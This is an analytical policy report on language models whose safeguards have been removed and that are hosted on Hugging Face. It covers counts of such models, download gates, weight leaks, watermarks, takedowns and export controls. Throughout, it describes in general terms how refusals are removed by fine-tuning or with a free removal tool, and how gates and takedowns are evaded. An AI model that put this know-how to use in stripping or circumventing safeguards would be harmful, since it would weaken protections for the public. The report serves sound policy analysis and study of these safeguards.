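Two journalists' counts rely on Hugging Face's own labels. An NPR story that WYSU carried in May 2026 reported over 6,000 models for one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July with at least one of three labels that indicate removed safeguards.

| Count | Data up to | How it found the models | Total |
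|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Keywords in names, labels and descriptions | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals, 12,360 repositories in all |
| WYSU (NPR) | May 2026 | Label for one removal method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Three labels | over 6,500 |

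Copies account for much of the difference. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their models were compressed versions of others. Excluding those leaves 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals in the later survey. Counts based on labels are lower because labeling is left to uploaders, and many don't do it. It is very unlikely that the number of safety-removed models fell from 12,360 to 6,500 between March and July.

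The studies also define these models differently. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including those that never had any. Their most downloaded example is Mistral 7B, which Mistral published in 2023 without moderation. The models in their study had about 179 million downloads in total, or 15,461 each on average. This is four times the total for Sokhansanj's collection, but some 73 million of the downloads were of seven models that Mistral and the research group EleutherAI released themselves. The larger total is therefore not evidence of greater demand for removing safeguards.

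The broad definition is useful because a criminal has no reason to care whether a model lost its safeguards or never had them. But it is the wrong definition for judging how much modifiers add, and 10a Labs deliberately counted only altered models.

A keyword search misses modified models with names that don't reveal the change, and picks up irrelevant ones. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", for example, and he kept doubtful cases. Lin and colleagues instead traced the relationships between models and datasets. A model is probably uncensored, whatever its name, if its description shows that it was trained on a dataset with all refusals deleted. The team built a network of 17,104 models and their datasets, labelled some by hand, and trained a program to infer the rest from their neighbours in the network. On models with known labels, the program was right about 99% of the time,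 compared with 74% for keyword matching.

Those known labels also came from what developers had written, so the team tested the models themselves by putting 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that the program had marked as uncensored. These models answered 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. This test is a strength of the study, and its result fits the gap in Sokhansanj's own compliance test. But the study's method relies on uploaders disclosing where a model came from, and they often don't. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training data.

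Hugging Face's record-keeping almost certainly explains why Lin and colleagues found that the first 36 uncensored models all appeared on March 2, 2022. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the site assigns that creation date to every model created before then.

### What the counts leave out

One repository may hold the same model in several sizes, and several accounts may each hold an identical file. The 12,360 repositories could therefore contain many more than 12,360 files but far fewer distinct models.

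Downloads are an even less reliable guide to the number of users. The public figures that Sokhansanj used include repeat downloads, and they were missing for 837 of his repositories. Some downloads involve no user, as when one popular piece of software fetches the same small model every time its developers run their automatic tests. Longpre and colleagues had access to internal records and could limit the count to one download per user per model per day. Even so, a later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that downloads do not measure how often people run a model.

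Hugging Face's download figures can also understate how many people use a model. One sexual role-play service that Lin and colleagues examined had over 14,000 active users and ran on two safety-removed models under new names. Its operators needed to download each model only once, and its customers don't appear in the figures.

Another weakness of the 10a Labs figures is that nobody compared GPT-5's sorting with human judgements. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates, so the search brought in a lot of irrelevant material, but we don't know how often GPT-5 wrongly rejected or kept a model. A modest error rate would barely affect the finding that a few accounts make most of the copies, but it could change the number of originals by hundreds.

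All of these counts start from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them, including 1,670 on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Sokhansanj had left out ModelScope partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Some of the 1,670 are probably ordinary base models that meet the broader definition, but the number is high enough to suggest that the regulation has gaps. The search also covered only models that had first appeared on Hugging Face, so it would have missed any that appeared only on a Chinese site.

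Private copies are even harder to count. Someone can keep a model on a home computer, put it on a company server or send it directly to a friend, and no hosting site will have a record of it. Casper and colleagues list tracing models after release among the field's unsolved technical problems.

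## What does a gate on the download page achieve?

A gate on a download page lets a developer decide who gets a model from that page and record who asked for it. It does not control what recipients do with the file. A developer can keep a model from the public by approving only a few recipients, but only as long as they all keep it private. Most popular gated models, however, are available to anyone who fills in a form.

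Gates are also fairly rare. In a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues found that gated models, including Meta's Llama series, accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in the first eight months of 2025, up from practically none in 2022. About two-thirds of those downloads only required people to accept conditions, and the rest also required them to share information about themselves.

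### What each kind of gate checks

A model on Hugging Face has no gate unless its author switches one on. According to the site's guide, *Gated models*, users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author. Approval is automatic by default, so the download can start at once. This kind of gate checks only that the user has an account and has clicked a button. AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* describes a similar gate on Amazon's cloud service, where a user who accepts a gated model's licence can use the model and train it further.

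Authors can add questions to the form. The guide's example has fields for company, country and purpose, and a box in which the user promises not to use the model commercially. The company field takes free text, and under automatic approval nobody has to read the answer before the user gets the files.

With manual approval, a model's author accepts or rejects each access request, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Meta screens some of its models this way, with uneven results. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user who had obtained the model through Meta's own site could not get it on Hugging Face. A reply explained that Meta's employees make these decisions and that other models were available "if you look for them". In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant from a Chinese university asked Meta to reopen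 a rejected request for an image model to use in robotics research.

A stricter gate checks identity or credentials. A demonstration page, Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, says applicants need a certificate in research training, which somebody still has to verify. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues suggest copying dbGaP and UK Biobank, two biomedical data collections that admit only trusted researchers and hold them to security standards. This is closer to a gated download as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes it, open "only to specific actors". But an identity check doesn't establish who will end up with the file. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns that people could get around such checks through theft or intermediaries, as they already do with restricted computer chips.

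Model authors can also block a whole region. Hugging Face offers a setting that blocks users in the European Union, and Tencent added it to Hunyuan3D-2, a model that turns images into 3D objects, according to the model's change history. The setting is meant for models whose terms prohibit distribution in the EU, so its purpose is legal compliance rather than preventing misuse. It works only on models that already have a gate, and it relies on IP addresses, which users can disguise by routing their connection through another country.

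Finally, a developer can release a model to a small group before everyone else. Casper and colleagues argue that this gives the developer time to watch for unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards before the full release. They found no mention of staged releases in the documentation of ten of the most widely adopted open-weight models of 2025, though some of the developers may have staged releases without documenting it.

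### Base models, modified versions and the means of modifying

Someone can get a model with its safeguards removed by downloading a version that somebody else has already modified, or by modifying the base model themselves, which requires the base model, software and some know-how. A restriction has to block both routes to make such a model unavailable.

A gate on modified versions makes them less convenient to get, but anyone who has the base model can still make another. Convenience matters because people tend to use whichever models are easiest to install. If every model with its safeguards removed were behind a strict gate, many people who now download one with a single command would probably give up. But one person willing to do the work could publish a new version without a gate, and everyone else could download that.

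Restricting the tools used to remove safeguards would have been more useful before November 2025, when the free tool that 10a Labs tracked made removal easy. That tool is now public, and it is far smaller and easier to copy than a model. People can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, with the same software that businesses use to adapt models for ordinary work. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to do this, even with a model built to resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

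The remaining option is to gate the base model, the only one of the three that a developer fully controls, and then only until its first release. This could close both routes, because nobody can modify a model they can't get. The gate would have to be strict from the first day, and everyone who passed it would have to keep the file private.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a gate of this kind in 2023. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running the model but gave out the weights case by case to academic researchers and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. One week later, on March 3, somebody made the weights available to the public by posting a link to a torrent of them on the forum 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file directly from one another, so no single website has to store it.

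Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it had released the model. Meta also asked websites to take down copies.

In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the LLaMA leak had been predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the model spreading. They also complained that the model itself had few protections. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it. The approval process had therefore been LLaMA's main safeguard, and the leaked model had few others to remove.

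After the leak, Meta made its models more widely available. It released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. People still had to request access on Meta's website, but the company was no longer trying to limit the weights to researchers. Later Llama models also have gates, which mainly require users to accept Meta's terms and identify themselves. The leak may not have caused this change, because Meta had its own reasons to want wide distribution. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

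### The chance of a single leak

If a developer gives a model to n people, each may leak it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps it private is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, meaning one recipient in a thousand would leak the model, the chance of a leak is about 1% with 10 recipients, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. It passes 50% at 693 recipients. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who repeatedly tries to get past a filter, but a leak is worse for the developer. The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak after it succeeds once, while a single public leak can supply everybody from then on.

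By the same formula, a developer with 1,000 recipients would need p to be below about one in 9,500 to keep the chance of a leak under 10%. No vetting process is likely to be that accurate, and the developer probably couldn't prove it if one were. When p is small, cutting it to a tenth lets the developer admit about ten times as many people at the same overall risk.

Most researchers would never post a model on 4chan, but a few might well do it, so the risk of a leak depends heavily on whether the developer admits one of those few. The risk also rises the longer people hold the file, and an outsider may steal a copy from a recipient who meant to keep it private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that researchers share things within their own circles, and that a developer cannot fully monitor whether they lend out passwords or pass on the weights. It calls gating "unreliable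 as a technical mechanism" for downloadable systems, but adds that gates still create barriers.

This is why the senators were right to ask how many researchers Meta had approved. If Meta had approved 1,000 people by early March, a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were reliable. If it had approved only ten, the leak would suggest poor vetting or very bad luck.

### Watermarks, contracts and penalties

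Developers can try to lower p by making recipients sign a contract with penalties for passing the model on. Penalties deter people only if the developer can find out who leaked the model. A watermark helps with this by hiding a different pattern in the weights of each recipient's copy. If a copy turns up in public, the pattern points to the recipient it came from.

Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, including quantisation and further training, can make some current watermarks undetectable. Watermarks spread across the weights can be more robust, but may not survive distillation or several kinds of tampering combined. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where the watermarks differ. A watermark is therefore more likely to help identify a careless leaker than a careful one.

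A watermarked model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face, where people soon noticed that it performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He did not say whether the watermark had helped identify the source. He commented on the post to suggest that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand its removal.

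The leaked model was an old one Mistral had built on Llama 2, so the company had little to lose. But a mild response also gives the next employee less reason to hesitate before leaking a model. The case also shows that a model can leak even when few people have access, because Mistral had given this one to only "a few selected customers".

Developers can prevent leaks more directly by not giving anyone the whole working model. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some weights on its own servers and the user runs the rest. The constant exchange of data slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues say it is not well understood how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. Developers could also make a model run only on particular secure hardware, which few users have. A third method is to release encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current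 versions can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b. These methods are alternatives to an open-weight release or steps on the way to one, because none of them lets the user run the full model independently.

### Do gates deter anyone?

A gate can be useful even if some people get around it. A form, a login and a wait of a few days will put off some people with only a passing interest in a model. Manual approval also lets a developer start with a few users and stop granting access if something goes wrong, although this may not delay wider access for long, as Meta found.

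Gates also create records. Hugging Face lets developers download a list of everyone who has requested access to a gated model, with names, email addresses and the time of each request. A developer can use the list to tell these people about a corrected version, and investigators can check it for a suspect's name, but it omits anyone who got the model elsewhere. The developer can also withdraw someone's access at any time, though this stops only future downloads.

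There is no good evidence that gates deter people from getting a model. Applicants' accounts of being refused show that manual approval turns people away from the official page, but not whether they got the model elsewhere. The finding that programmers favour easily installed models suggests that small obstacles matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of a gate. Hugging Face is well placed to run a proper test, either by putting the same model on two pages, only one of them gated, or by counting the people who reach a request form and leave.

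The evidence on people who modify models is less encouraging. In the 10a Labs survey, roughly 30% of repositories offering models with their safeguards removed derive from Llama, which has a gate, and about 30% from Alibaba's Qwen, which generally has none. Llama's popularity may explain its share, so the comparison can't rule out that the gate deterred some people. But it clearly did not stop others from getting Llama and altering it. They could avoid the gate by starting from someone else's copy. Longpre and colleagues list a compressed copy of Llama 3.2, apparently repackaged by someone other than Meta, among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025.

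### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

A gate can also make users agree to a licence that forbids removing safeguards. The ban would apply to few of the models in circulation. According to Longpre and colleagues, models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy accounted for 9.7% of downloads in 2025, down from 14.5% in 2023. Models under licences that allow open use accounted for 55%, and models with no documented licence for another 31%.

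Where a ban exists, finding violations is easy, because many uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards. Proving where a model came from is also becoming easier. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and comparing a single pair takes little computation. Acting on the result is harder. The developer has to identify the person behind an account, who may live in another country and may have taken the base model from a third party without agreeing to the developer's terms. Most accounts that publish models with their safeguards removed have published only one, so each case would achieve very little.

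After the 2023 leak, Meta tried to enforce its rights against copying rather than modification, complaining to the code-sharing site GitHub of "unauthorized distribution" and copyright infringement. By March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 3,000 repositories of Llama-derived models with their safeguards removed, many openly labelled as such. Meta may have acted quietly against some accounts, and a survey of what is online would miss models that have already been taken down. But with so many still publicly available, any enforcement against people who remove Llama's safeguards has probably been sporadic.

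## What happens when a hosting site takes a model down?

When a hosting site takes a model down, it stops downloads from that page, but people who already have the file keep it and can upload it elsewhere. Hugging Face seems to rarely take down models with their safeguards removed. Its rules do not clearly forbid them, and when it removed one in October 2026, it left similar ones up. Nobody has properly measured whether takedowns reduce the use of such models. The closest evidence is about image models. After one site deleted at least 50,000 of them, users re-uploaded about a tenth as many to Hugging Face within two months.

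### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Two clauses of Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 10, 2025, matter most here. One bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both appear in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives websites' terms. Another of its pages, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, records no change to the policy from the first capture in May to the latest on October 21, 2026.

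A typical model with its safeguards removed does not clearly fall under either clause. The first depends on what the content was designed for, and removing refusals isn't by itself a purpose. A novelist, a security tester and a thief can all use the same file. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removal only turns a model into "an answering machine". The second clause is hard to apply to any model, because a model writes malicious code only when somebody asks for it. If the ability to write such code were enough, the site would have to delete most good programming models, modified or not.

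The clauses don't state that removing a model's refusals counts as designing it to help with crimes. A site could reasonably adopt that rule, on the grounds that whoever removes the refusals knows the model will then help with crimes.

Another part of the policy concerns risk rather than purpose. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removes a model's refusals has arguably increased that risk. It is unclear who has this duty, because ConductAtlas' summary applies it to every user, while its index describes it as a rule for Australian users.

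Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its list as the technology changes, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria. The company could therefore remove all models with their safeguards removed without changing its policy.

Hugging Face also has milder options than removal. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes lowering a risky model's visibility on the site, asking the owner to make it private, and gating access to it, as well as disabling access. Under its policy, the company can also suspend or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute-settlement body.

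GitHub, which hosts program code, has written down more of its reasoning. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* expressly allows material that serves both attackers and defenders, on the grounds that security researchers benefit from it, and reserves restrictions for rare cases of very widespread abuse. For AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and a few other kinds of material, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says the company considers a project's context, including how its makers configure and market it. A test based on marketing is easy to apply but also easy to evade, because an uploader can delete the description and keep the file.

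### One removal in October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker reported for the AI news site Transformer that the same creator still had other models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face. One was another version of GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention attacks and which users could download after accepting conditions. The creator says this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

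So far, the removal fits the policy, since the deleted model was marketed for a forbidden purpose and the surviving one was not. But Stokel-Walker also found that models by other creators, advertised for offensive security, were still available. The makers of one said that in their tests it had produced working keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and ransomware. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating removed safeguards. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model marketed for attacks and kept others.

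The most likely explanation is that the company mostly acts on reports and doesn't search systematically for violations. This would not be surprising, since the site hosts more than three million models. It would also explain some older inconsistencies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden.

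Hugging Face can act quickly when a file is plainly malicious. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five that carried a hidden Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them. Two of the five, advertised as "uncensored", had gone up less than a week earlier. An ordinary safety-removed model is a much harder case, because a scanner can find a trojan's code in the file, whereas missing refusals show up only when somebody runs the model or reads its description. Even in this easier case, one of the five was still available from another registry.

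On September 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chip maker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would remain an open platform and support models "from every model builder". Stokel-Walker calls the deal a purchase but links only to that announcement, which describes an agreement, not a completed sale. It is too early to treat the October removal as Nvidia's policy or to expect a stricter one.

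### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

The best-documented mass takedown took place on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. Many of its models were small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular person, usually a female celebrity, and users made sexual images with them without that person's consent. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

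Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the banned models, and users spent it making copies. They organised on Discord, a chat service, where someone shared software that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were back online on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

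The uploaders hid what the models were by giving them generic names on Hugging Face, so a search for a celebrity would find nothing. They also built a website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. 404 Media found the re-uploads by searching this website for deleted models on a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

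Hugging Face could have used the same list to find exact copies without opening any images. It did not reply to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still up more than a week later, including at least one that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors, so these models violated it far more clearly than a language model that answers everything.

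Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By July 24, the company had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the main uploaders, although one mentioned the archiving project in their profile. Other models from the same accounts also remained. The company's spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not say whether the company was looking for the rest.

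The problem extended beyond re-uploads. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that seven would undress a woman in a photo when simply asked to. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that regulators in the EU and the UK are now paying attention.

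Civitai's takedown appears to have had some effect. Wagner and Cetinic found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. If about 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face, some 45,000 had not, even though hundreds of volunteers had advance warning and software built for saving them. The true loss was probably smaller, because volunteers were still uploading in July, may have used other sites too, and presumably saved the most popular models first. People who wanted a reuploaded model also had to know about the separate search site. In May, a 404 Media headline had called the ban "a major blow". That was a forecast, and the July figures are compatible with it.

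### The redistributor that disappeared

Something similar happened on a smaller scale to safety-removed language models in 2026. After the 10a Labs survey ended in March, the second-largest redistributor it had found, an account with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. 10a Labs does not say whether the site removed the account or its owner deleted it.

10a Labs presents the case as evidence that takedowns achieve little. It says that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". It infers this from the average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. It did not check which of the 936 models people could still get, or how easily, before and after the account disappeared.

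The inference is probably right for most of them. The originals stayed where they were, and anyone with suitable software can compress one again. The account held 11.5% of all copies, so if copies were spread over accounts at random, an original with only one copy would have had an 11.5% chance of losing it, and an original with two copies a 1.3% chance of losing both. But copies are not spread at random. One producer's models have more than nine each, so many others must have one or none, and for those, losing a single redistributor could leave no version that runs easily on a home computer.

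### How much a purge would remove

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point of the supply chain, so a site that wanted to reduce supply might start there. The three largest redistributors made 4,205 of the 8,164 copies (2,905, 936 and 364). Deleting their accounts would have removed 52% of the copies, or 36% of all 11,635 repositories when the 3,471 originals are included. One of the three accounts is already gone, and the other two held about 31% of the remaining repositories.

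Deleting those accounts would destroy a great deal of their owners' work and remove a convenient place for users to request new copies. It would also affect ordinary users, because only 6% of the third account's output consists of models with their safeguards removed, and closing it would delete more than 25,000 other repositories. A site could avoid this by deleting only the copies with their safeguards removed.

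Removing every original would go further, but the effect would not last unless the site kept removing new ones. At the end of the survey, producers were publishing about 338 new originals a month. At that rate, they would replace the 3,471 removed in a little over ten months.

That estimate assumes that producers would keep the same pace after their work was deleted, and that the pace over a few months around the release of an easy tool for removing safeguards was not a temporary burst. It also counts any new model as a replacement for any old one. In one respect, counting this way understates how fast supply would recover, because new models usually derive from newer and better base models, and a user might prefer 300 of those to 3,000 from 2024.

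Closing accounts as well would slow the refill somewhat. The 22 busiest producers made 31% of the originals. If they stopped and nobody took their place, output would fall to about 233 a month and the refill would take 15 months. But opening a new account is easy, and most producers have published only one model, so a ban would come after they had already released it.

The ten-month figure also applies only to a site that purges once. If Hugging Face removed new models continuously, the number online would equal the monthly output multiplied by the average number of months a model stayed up. With 338 new originals a month and an average of one week before removal, about 78 would be online at any time. With an average of a month, there would be 338, a tenth of the number in the survey.

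So the main obstacle may be finding new uploads rather than handling their volume. For most of the models that researchers now count, producers openly advertise that the safeguards are gone, because that attracts users. Under steady enforcement, producers would have good reason to copy the Civitai archivists, who used dull names on the hosting site and kept the real descriptions elsewhere. The site would then have to test models itself. Hash matching would catch exact re-uploads but not new compressed versions, since compressing a model changes its hash. But models that people can't recognise by name would also reach fewer users.

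### Backups in case of removal

Some people are preparing for takedowns that have not happened yet. Park (2026), writing on the PyTorch Korea forum, describes a members-only network that stores open-weight models as torrents across its members' computers. People join by application or invitation. Members earn credit for keeping files available to others, at four times the usual rate if theirs is the only copy. According to the network, open models should outlast the sites that host them.

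On November 30, 2026, the network's public catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of them safety-removed. Park checked the catalogue against Hugging Face and found that the files matched the originals there. All 30 source pages were still online and ungated the next day, so the network had not yet preserved any model that had been taken down, at least among the models it lists. The Internet Archive first recorded the site on November 1, a few weeks after Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version, but Park does not connect the two events.

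The network is hard to destroy because its catalogue contains enough information for somebody else to rebuild it if the site closes, and one surviving copy is enough to restore a model. But it is a very limited replacement for Hugging Face. Its 23 models are about 0.2% of the originals and copies in the 10a Labs survey, and the operators review each upload and accept only models with certain permissive licences. While the site is running, non-members can't easily get the files. A motivated person could apply for membership and wait, but someone who was merely curious would probably give up.

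### Do takedowns fail, or do they work on convenience?

10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is almost certainly true if availability means that a copy exists somewhere. Redistributors have spread copies across many accounts and at least two large registries, and a model that has been popular for a few weeks is also on private computers. A takedown would do almost nothing to stop a capable criminal, who needs only one copy and could also remove the safeguards themselves.

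But the same survey found that programmers build on whichever models are easiest to install, and that a model without compressed copies is effectively unavailable to them at scale. If so, a takedown can work without destroying every copy. It breaks links in installation instructions, removes the model from search results and leaves users unsure whether a re-upload is genuine. As the trojans in November showed, a stranger's "uncensored" model may contain malware. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is some way from handing such models to everyone.

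The second reading seems more plausible for casual users, and the Civitai figures give it some support. However, takedowns would deter these users only if every convenient source closed. Far more of the applications in the survey mention another registry than mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, so removing the models from Hugging Face alone would leave the most convenient route open. A user who loses one safety-removed model can also find another of similar ability in minutes. Removing a single model, as Hugging Face did in October, therefore probably changes almost nothing under either reading. Removing most of them from both sites at once might change a good deal, but no site has tried it.

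A hosting site could measure the effect of takedowns by staggering them. If it planned to delete 1,000 models with their safeguards removed, it could delete a random half immediately and the rest two months later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. It would need to count how many people, rather than downloads, still got each model or a close substitute, including from other registries. That would require cooperation from at least one other registry. If 10,000 people a month had been downloading the removed models and 9,000 more a month then downloaded copies or substitutes, the takedown would have displaced 90% of the demand and prevented 10%. The site should also time volunteers without special skills as they look for a working replacement, since the number of surviving copies is a poor measure of how hard they are to find.

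Researchers can run a simpler study now with the account that disappeared. Using 10a Labs' list of the account's 936 copies, they could check how many of those models still have a compressed version on Hugging Face or elsewhere, when each version appeared, and whether its downloads rose after the account vanished. They would then have a count of the surviving models instead of an assumption that the models survived, though without a randomly chosen comparison group they could not prove what caused any rise in downloads.

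## Can governments restrict the transfer of weights?

A government can restrict the transfer of weights fairly effectively while a single company holds them, but it loses most of that power once the company publishes them. American export rules exempt published software, and the controls that China proposed in October 2026 would exempt technology that is already public. A ban on using foreign models would restrict businesses much more than people running models at home, because regulators can identify and fine businesses more easily. In early December 2026, the United States had no general ban on exporting, importing or using open-weight models. The European Union imposed duties on developers, but these rarely applied to the people who remove safeguards.

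| Measure | Whom it binds | When it applies | Does it reach a copy already abroad? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on advanced weights, January 2025 | Holders of unpublished weights | Before a transfer | Only if unpublished | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Whenever a foreign national gets access | Only copies Anthropic controls | Lifted June 30, 2026 |
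| US Senate bill on Chinese AI, 2025 | Importers from China and exporters to it | On import or export | No | Not law |
| US disclosure plan, November 2026 | Companies using Chinese models | During use | No | Under discussion |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Exporters of listed technologies | Before export | Not if already public | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime |
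| EU AI Act | Developers supplying general-purpose models in the EU | At release and afterwards | Only through duties on its developer | In force |

### Export controls on unpublished weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the list of items that need an export licence. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bureau used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability.

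A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and the bureau would normally refuse one unless the destination was among 18 close allies. Companies based in the US or those allies didn't need a licence if they met security conditions, except for transfers to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had produced on chips made with American technology, and it applied again when a file already abroad moved to another country.

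The bureau was this strict because it reasoned that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

Even so, the bureau did not restrict published weights. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged the best open-weight models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for now. For example, small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies had built leading translation software on them. The bureau promised to keep monitoring the models in case the risks grew.

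The exemption also covered modified versions of published models, allowing at least 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, a fifth of the rule's threshold. The bureau wanted to protect people who adapt models for useful work, but removing safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that computation. Nearly every model with its safeguards removed would therefore have stayed outside the rule, however capable its base model was.

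A second exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted some closed models. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones, so a rule like this would cover only the few closed models still ahead of them.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it formally. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White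 House Official* (2025).

### The June 2026 directive

The government next used export law on models whose weights had never left their developer. The directive of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters bind only the company that receives them and take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the directive as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

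Commerce cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

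It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Sending the weights abroad clearly could, but a user of a hosted model receives only answers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

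The government's best reply may be that access is nearly as useful to foreign developers as the file if they can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a program's object code (the version a machine runs) as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should not make access to the model an export either.

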